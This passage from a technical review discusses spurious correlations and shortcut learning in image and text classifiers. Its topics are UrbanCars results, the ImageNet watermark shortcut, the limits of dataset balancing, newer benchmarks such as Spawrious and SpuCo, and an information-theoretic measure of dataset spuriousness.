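Most dominoes sets contain one spurious factor, but photographs usually contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, studies two at once using UrbanCars, the set mentioned in the first section. Each image has a car pasted in the centre of a background scene and another object to its right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck. The background might be an urban alley or a country forest road, and the second object might be a fire hydrant or a cow.

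Each of the two cues agrees with the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of the other. Both cues agree in 90.25% of images, only the first agrees in 4.75%, only the second agrees in 4.75%, and neither agrees in 0.25%. A training set of 10,000 images would contain 25 in which neither cue agrees with the type of car.

After standard training, a ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on data with the training mix. Accuracy was 82.3% when only the background was unusual, 86.4% when only the object was, and 28.4% when both were. The separate losses of 15.3 and 11.2 points add up to 26.5, but the loss when both were unusual was 69.2. Testing one cue at a time would have badly underestimated the network's dependence on them, because the remaining cue largely made up for the other.

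Correcting for one cue often increased reliance on the other. The accuracies below are calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report.

| Method | Labels used in training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| GroupDRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| GroupDRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
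| GroupDRO | Both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

With background labels, GroupDRO gained 9.5 points on images with unusual backgrounds but lost 17.3 on those with unusual objects. The two groups are equally common, so average accuracy across them fell, although it rose in the tiny group where both cues were unusual. Last-layer retraining did less damage but also corrected less. Even with both sets of labels, it correctly classified fewer than half of the images where both cues were unusual, a much weaker result than its success on Waterbirds would suggest.

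The theory of parity learning offers a likely explanation. The slowdown described earlier, which cuts the core gradient to 0.19 of its normal size at λ = 0.95, also applies to a second, independent spurious factor, so learning the background slows learning of the object. If balancing makes the background useless, the gradient for the object returns to full size, and the object is probably easier to learn than the type of car.

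Li and colleagues' training records fit this account. After one epoch, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The number of epochs also affected *Just Train Twice*, which relies on an early model's errors. It reduced dependence on the background and increased dependence on the object when the early model was trained for one epoch, but did the reverse when that model was trained for two.

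Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on one shared set of features. Each layer is trained on images with a different cue altered. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a test image contains and weights the final layers accordingly. The method's accuracy was 90.8% even when both cues were unusual. It needs no labels for individual images, but its users have to know which kinds of cue to alter.

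### A watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is still artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for several cues in ImageNet. They found that many training images of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the name of a factory or its contact person. None of the carton images in the validation set had one. To test for the shortcut, they added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W.

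The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7. CLIP models, which were trained on images and captions from the web and never fine-tuned on ImageNet, also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. One of their training sets also contains watermarked cartons.

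This is strong evidence for the first two claims. No experimenter created the cue, and adding it changed the models' answers in the predicted direction. But the cue probably doesn't explain the whole fall in accuracy. The ResNet's average predicted probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points, and a mark across the centre can also obscure the object.

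The size of the drop also doesn't show how much harm the watermark does in ordinary use, because ImageNet-W puts it on every image, whereas the natural watermark mostly affected one class in a thousand. On unmarked validation images, the ResNet gave "carton" an average probability of 0.07%, close to the 0.1% expected for one class among 1,000. A shortcut can strongly affect predictions when its cue is present and still have little effect on an ordinary test.

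The trade-off between cues was also less clear on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three images because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. Some pretrained models showed larger trade-offs. One model, pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and with only its last layer trained on ImageNet, lost 19.8 points on artistic renderings, compared with 50.4 for a standard model of the same architecture. But it lost 10.4 points when backgrounds were mismatched, compared with 5.4 for the standard model.

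### Factors that overlap

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that core and spurious factors are completely separate in their Boolean data, which may not be true of real data. Several of their calculations also depend on this separation. If the factors use the same inputs, a spurious factor could even help.

Suppose the core factor is x₁x₂x₃ and the spurious factor is x₁x₂. The two agree whenever x₃ is +1, so λ is the share of strings with x₃ = +1. A network that has learned the spurious product needs only one more bit to compute the label, as in a staircase function. Without that intermediate product, it would have to find all three bits together. However, learning x₁x₂ would also weaken the gradient and slow the network down, and experiments with separate blocks of bits can't show which effect is stronger.

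Many such overlaps are possible in photographs. A bird's outline helps identify its species but also suggests whether it is swimming, which correlates with water. Learning to detect the posture may make it easier for a network to learn the outline. It may also be impossible to remove one feature without damaging the other, as with hair colour and volume in CelebA.

Cues in photographs may be as hard to learn as the core factor, as they are in the harder dominoes and staircase sets. Methods that use an early model to guess which examples belong to the minority group failed on both sets. Qiu and colleagues report that these methods also identified minority groups poorly on all the real datasets they tested. This matches the results on generated data, but the cause may differ, since they also note that labels in text datasets such as MultiNLI and CivilComments can be ambiguous even to human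 annotators.

Ambiguity alone could make the methods fail. Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments are in the minority, and the early model gets them all wrong. If another 1,000 comments are ambiguous and the model disagrees with the given label on half of them, it makes 1,000 errors in total, only half of them in the minority. The Jaccard score would be 0.5 even though the model had a perfect simplicity bias on the clear cases. Similar failures on generated and natural data may therefore have different causes.

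### Why balancing words cannot remove every shortcut

In dominoes, balancing the four groups removes the only spurious correlation. A similar approach in text is to add or remove examples until no single word predicts the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that this can't succeed because models can still use other correlations, and that a fully balanced dataset would lose useful knowledge about language and the world.

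Four very short film reviews illustrate the first problem:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| good | Positive |
| not good | Negative |
| bad | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

If "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" are equally common in a set of reviews, the words "good", "bad" and "not" each appear in as many positive reviews as negative ones. No single word then predicts the label, but combinations of them still do. A model could learn that "not bad" means a positive review and then misclassify "not bad, but an hour too long". Even if "not bad" were balanced as well, longer combinations could still predict the label.

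Parity data show what happens as more correlations between words and labels are removed. If each bit records whether a word is present, and no combination of fewer than k bits correlates with the label, then all the information about the label must come from products of at least k bits. A k-bit parity has this property, and such functions are very hard to learn by gradient training. If someone continued until no product of any length correlated with the label, positive and negative labels would be equally likely for every possible text, which would remove the shortcut but also leave nothing to learn.

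The second problem is that individual words often carry legitimate evidence. "Excellent" is more common in favourable reviews, and a reader who ignored that would understand less. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point about negative words in existing benchmarks, since removing one can change a sentence's meaning. Balancing the data to remove one known, irrelevant cue, such as a date in the answers, can still help. The argument is only against aiming to remove all single-word correlations.

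### Designs between dominoes and natural images

Some datasets have more realistic images than dominoes but give the experimenter less control. *Spawrious* (2023) uses a text-to-image model to produce pictures of dog breeds against chosen backgrounds, with natural-looking lighting and poses. The experimenter can still set the correlation between breed and background, but the image generator may introduce other cues that the experimenter didn't choose and may not notice.

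*Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides two more datasets with SpuCo, a software package for comparing correction methods. SpuCoMNIST uses handwritten digits and lets the experimenter vary the difficulty of the spurious feature and the noise in the labels and features. SpuCoAnimals uses ImageNet photographs in four classes, with two spurious correlations.

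On SpuCoMNIST, methods that guess the groups had trouble finding subtle spurious features, which agrees with the results on harder Boolean data. Even a small share of wrong labels harmed methods that optimise for the worst group, because these methods give extra weight to examples with high loss, and a mislabelled example has high loss as long as the network predicts its true class. Existing methods were also not very effective on SpuCoAnimals. Researchers can use the digits in SpuCoMNIST to isolate a cause and the photographs in SpuCoAnimals to check whether the problem also occurs in natural images.

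Joshi and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including *Spawrious* and Li's datasets, for having a single cue that is easy to learn, although Li's UrbanCars has two. Their objection to Waterbirds is better supported. With pretrained networks, the correction methods they tested had worst-group accuracies from 71.7% to 92.7%. Standard training scored between 65.7% and 80.1%, depending on details such as data augmentation and when training stopped. With random starting weights, no method exceeded 51.9%, about what guessing would give. This fits earlier evidence that success on Waterbirds depends on pretrained features.

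### Measuring how spurious a dataset is

K requires two trained models. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, propose a measure that describes the dataset without training a classifier. *Partial information decomposition* divides what two sources reveal about a label Y into four parts. Here the sources are the core part of the image, F, and the spurious part, B:

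I(Y; F, B) = unique to F + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

The left side is the mutual information in bits. Redundant information is available from either source alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. In two-bit parity, for example, neither bit alone provides any information about the label, but together they provide one bit of synergistic information.

Halder and colleagues measure spuriousness by the information about the label Y that is unique to B. This is the smallest value of the conditional mutual information I(Y; B | F) over all joint distributions that leave the relationships between Y and B and between Y and F unchanged. It is zero exactly when some random transformation of F could replace B for predicting Y.

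If the vehicle in a dominoes image defines the label, then F already determines Y and the digit adds nothing. Under this definition, the unique information in the digit is therefore zero at every value of λ, even at 0.99, where networks rely on the digit almost completely.

The published values aren't zero because Halder and colleagues estimate them from compressed images. A network called an autoencoder learns to reconstruct each half from a short code and sorts the codes into clusters. The estimate uses only the cluster numbers. Halder and colleagues compared the estimates with the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each dataset.

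| Dataset | Unique to B, unbalanced | Worst group, unbalanced | Unique to B, balanced | Worst group, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 | 29.75% | 0.0001 | 86.60% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 | 90.73% | 0.0002 | 91.42% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 | 79.79% | 0.246 | 86.94% |

Within each dataset, balancing the groups lowered the measure and raised worst-group accuracy. When Halder and colleagues mixed land and water backgrounds or combined the two digits, the measure also fell and accuracy improved. But this relationship does not hold between datasets. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have almost the same value, yet their worst-group accuracies differ by 61 points.

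The estimates also show how much information the compression loses. On Dominoes 1.0, the vehicle's clusters carry about 0.015 bits about the label, although the vehicle itself would carry a full bit if cars and trucks are equally common. The digit's clusters carry about 0.188 bits. If those clusters separate zeros from ones well, that value corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.75, which would help explain why the network did so well on its worst group.

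Halder and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the data can greatly affect the estimates. In the balanced version of Dominoes 2.0, the groups are equal, so the digit is unrelated to the label and its unique information should be zero, but the estimate is 0.246.

The estimator can be read more favourably as a measure of how easily information can be extracted. Digits form clear clusters and vehicles don't, so the digit appears to have information that the vehicle lacks. That would bring the measure closer to simplicity bias, but it would then depend on which features an autoencoder extracts easily, and these may differ from the ones a pretrained ResNet extracts easily. Halder and colleagues also note that someone must first separate the core and spurious parts of the data. This takes a straight cut for dominoes and an outline of each bird for Waterbirds, but most photographs and nearly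 all text can't be divided this way.
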